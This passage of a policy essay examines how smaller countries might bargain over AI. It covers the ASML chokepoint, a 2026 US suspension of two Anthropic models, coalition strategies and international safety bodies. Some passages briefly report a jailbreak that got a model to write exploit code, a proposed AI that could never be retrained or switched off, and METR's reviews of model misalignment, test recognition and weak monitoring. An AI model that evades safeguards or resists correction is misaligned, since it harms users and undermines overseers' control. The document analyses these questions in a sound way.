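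The Netherlands did gain from the United States restricting its own companies first, which an American official called a "down payment" on an agreement with its allies. This dealt with an old Dutch complaint that American equipment was helping Chinese factories manage without EUV. ASML also gained months of additional sales, and the American rule of October 2023 let the Dutch government tell China that the Netherlands had no choice.

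However, Dylan doubts that ASML's monopoly explains these gains. The United States would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected this to slow Chinese chip production. The two governments had agreed in advance when the Dutch rules would take effect, so the delay was not a later concession. American officials could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule from the start, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration valued its alliances. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay.

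This is good evidence that the United States did not feel threatened, although former officials may prefer to remember being in control. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if the Netherlands had threatened the United States, because it never did. The Dutch government also conceded more than it would have chosen to by itself, and Dylan's interviewees generally agreed that it would not have imposed the controls at that time without American pressure.

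### Why the monopoly brought more pressure than power

According to Dylan, a smaller country needs three things to gain influence from a chokepoint. The great power must have no easy substitute, it must stand to lose more than the smaller country if supplies stop, and the smaller country must be able to withstand retaliation long enough. ASML clearly meets the first condition.

It is doubtful whether the Netherlands meets the other two. Stopping EUV deliveries would badly hurt the American chip industry, but it would also destroy much of ASML's business. Less than 1% of the company's 2025 revenue came from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). The United States could also cut off American parts or retaliate in trade, finance or military protection. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection too, so their chokepoints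 have the same weakness.

In September 2025 the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, to stop the company from moving operations to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which severely disrupted European and Japanese carmakers. China also produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned exports of it to the United States in 2024.

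American pressure on the Netherlands has increased since the talks. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chip-making machines in China. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply its own controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. China is likely to account for about a fifth of ASML's sales this year. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

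The Dutch government has so far relied on lobbying. It is working with France, Germany and the European Commission against the US bill to restrict ASML, and may consider countermeasures with the EU if the bill passes (Ma, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, 2026). In December, Senator Ruben Gallego said that the bill was too broad and that Congress might postpone it (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). A postponement would show that an ally can influence the details of American policy, or at least benefit from disagreements in Congress, but not that the Netherlands could use ASML to change how American companies develop AI.

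Some analysts are more optimistic. Umair Ghori argues in Bond University's *Why Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI’s future* that the balance would shift "overnight" if the Netherlands merely suggested that its export controls were conditional. This threat is more realistic than a refusal to supply American customers, because the United States needs Dutch help to keep EUV machines out of China. But the United States could respond with its own controls on ASML. Carrying out the threat would also help China make more advanced chips, which would conflict with the aim of a treaty limiting them.

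The chokepoint has worked much better against China, where the Netherlands and the United States acted together. ASML says that it knows the location of all 340 EUV machines it has made, and that none is in China. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has told ASML that one may have reached China, but that he has published no evidence. If ASML is right, the restriction has held for seven years. A chokepoint can therefore help enforce an agreement that the United States supports, but it has not yet given any supplier much power to make the United States accept one.

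The main reply to this pessimism is that the Netherlands negotiated alone. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj accepts that ASML brought the Netherlands more American pressure, but argues that no group of smaller countries has seriously tried to combine its chokepoints. Such a group might bargain for benefits such as access to frontier models. The Netherlands would bring lithography, South Korea memory and Japan chip-making equipment, so the United States would find it harder to replace or punish them all. The essay concedes that Washington might still win the members over one at a time. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that each EU member controls its own exports, which would make it especially hard for European countries to act together.

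### How chokepoints weaken

A supplier that uses a chokepoint encourages its customers to find a way around it. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes how South Korea developed its own producers of chip-making chemicals after Japan restricted exports to it in 2019. In the ASML talks, some American officials similarly feared that if they used the Foreign Direct Product Rule, allied companies would design their products without American parts.

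Since 2019, China has had a strong reason to replace ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, but that it had not yet made any working chips. The Chinese government wants the machine to make them by 2028. Most industry experts think a fully functional machine could take a decade, though they admit that China is progressing faster than they expected.

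Chinese chipmakers use older DUV machines to produce circuits that previously required EUV, by printing each layer several times, a technique called multi-patterning. They have also upgraded old ASML machines to make 7-nanometre chips, according to CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026). These methods cost more and produce more faulty chips, but a government that considers AI vital may accept that. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says further limits would only make Chinese companies develop their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in this argument, though South Korea's response to Japan gives it some support.

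The new American plants would weaken Taiwan's and South Korea's positions in a different way. TSMC and SK Hynix would still own them, but the plants and their workers would be under American jurisdiction, so a foreign government could less easily cut off supplies. The effect on ASML would be much smaller, because new chip plants need lithography machines too. Some European officials fear that the United States also wants ASML to move more of its business there. The Dutch government is spending about €2.5 billion on infrastructure and education to keep the company from expanding elsewhere.

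Customers can also stockpile components before a restriction takes effect. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to China in December 2024, just before American controls blocked such sales. That would be enough for 875,000 AI chips at eight stacks per chip. Stockpiling works less well for lithography machines because ASML's engineers have to maintain them, which is why the MATCH Act covers servicing as well as sales.

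Finished chips do not need this kind of support from their makers. If every supplier stopped work, companies would still have the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips they have already bought. The suppliers could prevent compute from growing much further, but they could not enforce a limit as low as MIRI's, which a tiny fraction of those chips could exceed.

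## How smaller countries could bargain together

The Netherlands negotiated alone over its chokepoint and gained little. In June 2026, an American order cut off many other countries' citizens from two of the world's most capable AI models, which gave their governments something to negotiate about too.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic, an American company, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June as two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and repair software flaws.

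On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

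The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic then found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

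The order came in a Commerce Department letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes it as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a regulation on exports that help military intelligence in listed countries such as Russia and China, although the order applied to foreigners from all countries. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

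Neither provision is likely to cover answering questions over the internet. Giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology, and someone who types in a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. The department has treated ordinary cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on the first model's answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but this offered foreign customers little reassurance because the order took effect within hours and courts take much longer to act.

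On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and had promised to give the government more early access to important new models for testing. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

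### How the allies reacted

In early June the EU negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, but the agency lost it within days (German Marshall Fund, *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). The European Commission responded on 14 June that such measures should not discriminate against partners (Reuters, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*, 2026). To regain access, the Commission had to negotiate with the White House instead of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

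The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in France that week. President Macron called the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026)). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen appealed to common interest and the two sides' "complementary strengths" (The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026)). The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, and Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026)). A diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026)).

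Washington has continued to control who gets access to American models since then. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In late September, Washington asked American companies to stop giving new models to Britain's AISI, saying that the United States should test them first. It reversed this in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that the administration had not published its rules for frontier models by then, so outsiders could not tell whether the rules prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

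### Four strategies

Researchers have proposed several ways for smaller countries to respond.

| Strategy | What members would do | What they would want |
|---|---|---|
| Trade coalition | Restrict trade with countries outside an agreement | A halt to superintelligence |
| Chips for access | Keep supplying the American chip industry | Guaranteed use of frontier models |
| Joint frontier project | Pay for a model of their own | Independence from American suppliers |
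| Allied partnership | Join a project led by the United States | A share in its control and benefits |

These are still mostly proposals. Canada prefers to build its own capacity and join coalitions on particular issues, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*. Before Canada's summit with the EU in Montreal, a group of Canadian experts called for a "Middle Power Charter" (Tapscott, 2026, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to support such cooperation.

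### A trade coalition against superintelligence

In the most confrontational strategy, smaller countries would first form an agreement without the United States or China. Members would adopt verification rules like those in MIRI's draft treaty, then press all other countries to accept them. They would stop selling AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of their AI services. The Chemical Weapons Convention set a precedent by barring its parties from trading the most dangerous chemicals with non-members.

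Members would agree in advance on penalties that increased as an outsider moved closer to superintelligence. They would start with tighter export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. Members would take each step together, so that the target had to spread its retaliation among them. In an extreme case, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

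The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would meet both thresholds without any other members, with roughly 21% of GDP and 23% of population. They would control lithography, but not advanced fabrication or memory. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands could stop most production of advanced chips, but they have only about 11% of GDP and 4% of population. The thresholds would therefore measure a coalition's size, but would be a poor guide to how much pressure it could apply.

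To put serious pressure on the United States, the coalition would need at least South Korea and Taiwan, for memory and fabrication. It would also need Japan and the Netherlands, so that American companies could not build replacement plants with Japanese and Dutch equipment. The coalition would have less to withhold from China, because American export controls already deny China the best chips and machines. It could still withhold older equipment and repairs, but it would depend more on closing large markets such as the EU and India to Chinese goods. The coalition would also have to press both powers at once, because slowing only American developers would help China take the lead and give Washington a good argument for resisting.

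MIRI's researchers argue that an agreement can work without every country if its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. That is plausible for a coalition that includes the United States. But the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). A coalition with neither country could slow the growth of that infrastructure but could not shut it down.

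Members would have to expect retaliation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what Washington might do even if smaller countries only developed more of their own AI capacity. It could attach conditions to exports of AI chips, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its powers over semiconductor trade, or exploit its allies' need for military protection. An embargo would provoke a harsher response. China could withhold gallium and other materials. Members would also have given up American and Chinese AI services, so they would face something like the June suspension permanently.

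Each member of the coalition would be tempted to leave and let the others carry on. Suppose ten equal members together raise the chance of a worldwide halt by 30 percentage points, or three points each. If each values a halt at 20% of a year's GDP, its own membership is worth 0.6% of GDP to it, but retaliation costs it 1%.

- All ten stay: each gains 0.30 × 20% = 6% of GDP, at a cost of 1%.
- One leaves: it gives up 0.03 × 20% = 0.6% of GDP and saves 1%.

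A member gains by leaving, although everyone does better if all ten stay. If the others punished a departure with trade restrictions that cost the leaver 0.5% of GDP, staying would be better, but only by 0.1%. The United States could offer more than that with a small tariff exemption. Members would also differ in practice, and South Korea's departure would do far more damage than an average member's, which gives it more reason to stay and Washington more reason to buy it off.

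The result depends heavily on how much governments fear superintelligence. In this example, a government that valued a halt at more than a third of a year's GDP would stay in the coalition without the threat of punishment. A government that believed its citizens' survival was at stake would value a halt far more. The coalition therefore needs members who are convinced of the danger, or who at least fear permanent domination by whichever country builds superintelligence first.

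Even a united coalition might run out of ways to apply pressure. If the United States or China believed it was a few months from a decisive advantage, it could accept complete isolation for that long. Members would then have to give up or use force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would accept that a training run is one. Bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres could also start the kind of war the agreement is meant to prevent. Economic penalties would work best early, but fewer governments would be alarmed enough to impose them then.

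### Chips in return for access

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests a friendlier bargain in a plan that was online before the suspension. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and leave other countries far behind. It proposes that smaller democracies help the United States stay ahead of China and demand continued access to frontier AI in return. Their companies would get the same commercial terms as American ones, and their armed forces would get comparable access.

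Forethought hopes access alone might keep these countries prosperous. AI companies may capture only a small part of the value their models create, because a model also needs factories, workers, skills and customers to be useful. Most of those are outside the United States. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on several developers competing on price and on access continuing for years, even as the United States needs its suppliers less and less.

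The plan suggests that smaller countries could protect their access by hosting data centres for American AI companies, buying shares in them, and using their models so widely that a cut-off would be expensive. These steps would give the companies a reason to lobby for foreign customers. But the June suspension shows the limits of such support, because Anthropic obeyed the order at once, even though it objected in public and worked to restore access. A contract with a company can secure an ally in Washington, but only the American government can promise not to issue such an order.

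Such a promise would need careful wording. The loss of access on 12 June would not have broken a simple guarantee of equal treatment, because Americans lost the models too, but returning Mythos 5 only to American organisations two weeks later would have broken it. Allies would probably want advance notice, an exemption for agencies that defend hospitals and power grids, and an agreed remedy.

As a last resort, Forethought proposes that the smaller countries threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if the United States refuses them access to its models. Forethought admits that this is far outside what politicians now consider possible. The threat is close to absurd for Taiwan, which relies on American support against China. The Netherlands would run up against American export controls, which already cover ASML's machines. These countries also don't need to change sides to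 get Chinese AI, because they can download Chinese models that do most of what Fable 5 does, according to the German Marshall Fund. That gives them a useful alternative in negotiations, but it also makes access to American models less valuable.

Forethought proposes that allies later demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. They would also press for a superintelligence designed to refuse to help conquer them. Forethought accepts that making this binding would require the United States to hand over power to an AI it could never retrain or turn off. It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to either demand.

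Brookings rejects all threats, arguing that using chokepoints as pressure would provoke the confrontation that smaller countries should avoid, and that their suppliers' importance already gives both sides a reason for restraint. It prefers that they pool public purchasing of AI for power grids, hospitals and railways. This is safer, but the United States may dislike even that. It leads Pax Silica, an initiative on secure AI supply chains whose 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU. According to a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August, signing is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is not publicly known whether the department sent the letter. In November the United States and eight partners also agreed to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United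 States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*. The United States is therefore already organising many of the suppliers that a coalition would need.

### A frontier model of their own

Smaller countries would not need to ask for access if they could build an equally good model. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argues in *The Moonshot* that only this strategy would make them truly independent, and calls the alternatives "sovereignty theatre". He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years and expects each six months of delay to add $100 billion. His ideal group would be the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

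They could afford it, since $125 billion a year is about a third of one per cent of their combined GDP. It would still be far less than the more than $700 billion that five American technology companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI, according to Brookings. The EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for large AI computing centres.

The project would operate like a private company, with little interference from the governments that paid for it. It would hire leading engineers away from American laboratories and give them roughly three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. By comparison, Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) is more optimistic about the hardware. It argues that European and other mid-sized economies probably have, or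 could soon have, enough computing capacity to build a frontier model within a few years, though keeping up would need much more investment.

Leicht himself thinks the project probably won't happen. Finance ministries would have to borrow heavily for something with no clear customers, and the United States could stop it. The engineers would need American chips and, at least at first, American AI coding tools. An administration that had just withheld Fable 5 from foreigners would have little reason to help them build a version it could not control. Members might have to threaten to hold back memory or lithography machines to get the chips, so they would still need the bargaining power the project was supposed to make unnecessary.

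guywj suggests that countries first pool their chokepoints and bargain for access. If the coalition could not hold together, they would find out before spending $500 billion. This is a good financial argument, but a failed threat would do other harm, since American companies would hurry to find new suppliers.

Some proposals would cost less than a joint frontier project. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the leading companies competing. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) recommends that smaller countries concentrate on using frontier AI well in their economies and governments. Of these options, an open model would be the hardest to switch off. But that would also be a problem for a safety treaty, because nobody could recall the model's weights. A successful frontier project would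 add another competitor to the race, and the best safety argument for building one is that its owners could offer to stop it when negotiating a treaty.

### A partnership led by the United States

Belfield's fourth institution, proposed in 2024, is an American-led public-private partnership. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would carry out frontier training runs together at a few heavily guarded sites. He would again offer access to advanced chips as a reason to join.

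The partners would first agree on and run a pilot project. If it went well, they would invest more, absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield argues that a joint project would be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than one run by a large company or a single state. It would also make a treaty easier to verify, because inspectors would have fewer sites to watch.

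It is less clear why the United States would share control. Its companies already lead and can raise far more money than its allies have offered. Its allies' best contribution is components, which they sell to those companies anyway. The German Marshall Fund reports that in June the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked G7 leaders for a US-led coalition with binding safety standards and shared access to advanced models. But they wanted common rules between governments and did not propose merging their companies.

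The allies would also worry that an American government leading the project could lock them out, as it did in June. They could ask for votes on the project's decisions, or for copies of the weights to keep on their own territory. The copies would protect them against a cut-off, but each one would give thieves another target. China would see a Western alliance building the most powerful AI it could and planning talks only for the last stage.

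### Bargaining for safety and bargaining for access

Governments that want safety and governments that want access could join the same coalition and then disagree about whether to restrict or expand the supply of chips. Those seeking safety would withhold chips to limit the training of dangerous models, while those seeking access would offer more chips to get the newest models as early as possible. If Forethought's bargain worked, American companies would have a steady supply of hardware and many more paying customers, which would help them train larger models. If it failed and members turned to China, they would speed up China's AI development instead.

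The two aims also compete within a single negotiation. If a coalition asked the United States for both a pause and guaranteed access, Washington could offer access alone, a much smaller concession because it brings American companies revenue. Members who had joined for commercial reasons would want to accept, and the coalition would lose the chokepoints it needed for the pause.

Some kinds of access serve safety. AISI's testers need models before release, and defenders need them to find software flaws before attackers do. Neither use requires public access. A coalition could therefore give priority to access for safety institutes and cyber defence agencies, which would be valuable whether or not governments later agreed to stop development.

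A halt would also make general access easier to promise. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the models already on sale would stay the best available for years, and countries without a frontier company would keep buying from those with one. A treaty could require the models' owners to sell to every member on equal terms. The owners would lose little, and the requirement would address the complaint that a freeze protects whoever is ahead.

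### Countries that supply no essential component

Most countries make nothing the AI industry could not buy elsewhere, but a treaty still needs many of them to join. A developer could move forbidden training to a country that had not joined, and smugglers already send chips through third countries. Countries with cheap electricity or minerals can also choose whose data centres and supply chains to support. In the trade coalition, large populations count directly towards the threshold, and the chip-making countries would fall far short without members such as India, Indonesia, Nigeria or Brazil.

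Smaller countries can also join an organization led by a larger power. China launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which has also signed Pax Silica. Chinese developers give away capable models, so a treaty that offered only access to AI would compete with free alternatives. It would have to offer better models, the hardware to run them or support that doesn't come with a downloaded model.

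Smaller countries could follow the nuclear bargain and negotiate together for *benefit sharing*, which means passing on some of the gains from a technology to countries that did not develop it. Belfield would have an international AI agency check compliance and promote research, access and benefit sharing. Members could receive advanced chips, a guaranteed amount of computing time, cheap use of approved models for health or farming, and training for their engineers.

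Protection from cyberattacks might matter more to some smaller countries than economic growth. A country with few security specialists cannot do much against attackers who use AI, but a treaty could give it early warnings and help with repairing its software. This help would be easier to provide than a share of profits, and the countries providing it would benefit too, since attackers often work through poorly protected computers in other countries.

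A vote would be a larger concession for the great powers, and MIRI's current draft gives most members no vote. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals from Astralis Foundation, suggests that smaller countries could also serve as independent evaluators or neutral verifiers.

All of these benefits would need a reliable source of money or computing time. The nuclear treaty promised help with civil technology, but let the countries providing it decide how much to give. An AI treaty could fix each contribution, for example as a share of the chips in every registered data centre. One per cent of the world's 20 million frontier chips would be about 200,000, far more than most countries could buy. The chips could stay in their data centres, where inspectors could still monitor their use. But the operators could cut users off, and countries that remember June 2026 would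 want some of the chips on their own soil.

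## What an international safety body would do and why states would trust it

Somebody would have to hand out that computing time, keep the chip register and decide whether a model had passed its tests. Most proposals give this work to an *international safety body*, an organisation serving several states that assesses advanced AI, sets standards for it or inspects it. They differ in how much of it they assign to one body. *International AI Institutions*, a review for the Institute for Law and AI, sorts 49 proposals into seven models, ranging from a panel that summarises research to an agency that enforces bans.

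### Seven jobs

The table divides the work by task, and leaves out the political forums and joint laboratories that the review also covers.

| Job | What the body would need | Existing organisation it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the science | Published research and, ideally, company data | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Setting standards | Technical experts, and members willing to adopt the results | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
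| Testing models | Access to unreleased models, and secure computers | National AI safety institutes |
| Certifying countries or firms | Regulators' or companies' files, and the power to refuse | Financial Action Task Force (FATF) |
| Inspecting | Chip records and a right to enter data centres | IAEA and OPCW |
| Handling incidents | A duty on members to report quickly | World Health Organization's emergency alerts |
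| Sharing benefits | Money, chips or models to distribute | The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank |

Summarising the science is the least threatening job, because a panel of scientists gives no orders. The job would be harder for AI than for climate change. Climate researchers can measure the atmosphere without permission, but companies keep much of the evidence about frontier AI private. The IPCC also built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments. A panel on AI would have much less settled science to report, and might mainly publicise its members' disagreements.

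Belfield points out that national safety institutes can create an international standard simply by agreeing on the steps for a particular test, if each country then writes those steps into its own rules. Research cited in the review found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. A new body would therefore do better to start with agreement on how to measure a model's hacking ability than with agreement on how much of it to allow.

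Testing and inspection require the most sensitive access. Testers may need to use a model before its release and with its safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

An incident office depends on prompt reports. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. One proposal in the review would let an AI body issue "red notices" about dangerous systems, modelled on Interpol's alerts, and would let developers contest them before an arbitration board. Developers would want that board because a mistaken notice could drive away most of a company's customers within days.

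The closest precedent for benefit sharing is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that lose their normal supply. A similar reserve of computing time might reassure governments that lost access to Fable 5 in June.

One organisation need not do all seven jobs, and some of them conflict. Companies will probably report accidents sooner to an office that does not also decide whether they may sell their models. American pilots, for example, send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, the space agency, because pilots did not trust the aviation regulator with them when the scheme was set up.

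### Certifying countries instead of models

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws). It would check whether a country's regulator met international standards and leave the regulator to oversee companies. Members would restrict trade with uncertified countries, and with countries whose products relied on AI from uncertified ones. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to uncertified countries. The plan covers only civilian AI.

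The safety body is modeled partly on ICAO, which audits how governments oversee aviation, and FATF, which audits how they enforce rules against money laundering. FATF publicly lists the countries with the weakest controls, which makes banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them.

Suppose that a Canadian company plans a model called Heron, and that the standard covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

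1. The company tells Canada's regulator that it will use 50,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilisation that comes to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the standard applies. The company also submits a risk assessment and its plan for protecting the weights.
2. The regulator approves the run and tests Heron during and after training. It finds a jailbreak that gets Heron to help attack power grids, and refuses to allow a release until the company fixes it.
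3. International auditors visit the regulator. They read the law, ask how many engineers the regulator employs and pick some files to examine, including Heron's. They check that the company declared the run on time, that the regulator carried out every required test and that its refusal really did stop the release.
4. The organisation certifies Canada for, say, three years. Heron gets no certificate of its own, but other members can buy it because it comes from a certified country.

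The main attraction of the design is that the auditors never need Heron's weights or code. They learn how Canada regulates AI, which would be of little use to a rival developer. The organisation could also offer to do the monitoring for governments that cannot yet do it themselves.

But the auditors judge the regulator's work mostly from its files. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) describes two common ways for certification to fail. The holder may display the symbol without following the rules, or follow the rules without achieving their purpose. In Heron's case, the regulator might approve the file without looking closely, or it might run every required test properly and miss a danger that the tests do not cover.

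Aviation had a failure of this kind when the American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings led the flight-control software to push their noses down. The regulator had plenty of laws, staff and experience, so an international audit of these would probably have missed the problem.

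The trade restrictions would also be hard to apply. A customs officer cannot tell which AI model was used to design a car, so members would have to rely on what exporters told them. Members would also find it easier to punish a small economy than a large one. In 2023 FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine had asked it to.

### Belfield's agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor companies and data centres directly, though he sees the difference from Trager's design as one of degree. If Heron's developer had used its data centre for a second, undeclared training run, the agency's inspectors might find it. Auditors who visited only the regulator would miss it unless the regulator had already found it.

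The agency would also have a *dual mandate* like the IAEA's, to spread the benefits of frontier AI and guard against its dangers.

Belfield expects the agency to grow out of existing cooperation in five stages. National safety institutes would first test the newest models, then arrange to share data and divide the research among themselves. International summits would turn their methods into common standards. Monitoring would begin with simple checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and kept to the security levels in them. Remote monitoring of chips would follow. In the last stage, inspectors would visit the largest data centres and check a few randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. The first four stages would need little new law, so governments could learn whether the agency was useful before giving it much power.

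The dual mandate gives countries without a frontier company a reason to join, but it also gives the agency a conflict of interest. Staff whose budget and reputation depend on spreading AI may be slow to say that a model is too dangerous to share. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until Congress split it up in 1974. Separate departments with separate budgets would help. Wider access could also put dangerous abilities in more hands, so the agency would need to decide which models were safe to share before promising them to anyone.

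### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Neither body exists, but METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done similar work inside a company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through *misalignment*, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It supports this with eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

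Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report to work from. The company had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples, left out of the public one, that led them to think Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested.

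So the reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but they could not run their own experiments or look for evidence that was not in the report. A month earlier, METR had done some testing on a model called Claude Mythos 5.1, but still relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1* (METR, 2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days to try the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

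Anthropic has since given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would be able to see much of what employees see. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of its risk analyses. Anthropic can still redact confidential information, but METR may say that Anthropic has done so and whether the redactions affected METR's findings.

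The first results appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will take over AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster.

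Readers could see everything the reviewers wrote in October, but the reviewers had seen little. METR had seen far more in November, though readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR still had to use judgement, because it found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

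METR has not behaved like a captured evaluator. In May, for example, METR (2026) agreed with an earlier Anthropic report on automated research but found its evidence inadequate. The concern about authority is much stronger, and a treaty could address it by giving an international body a right of access that no company could withdraw. The body could also assign evaluators to companies, whereas Anthropic chooses its own. Friendships would be harder to address, because most people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them or know people who do. The body could at least bar its staff from owning shares in those companies and make them wait before taking jobs there.

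### Earning the trust of rival states

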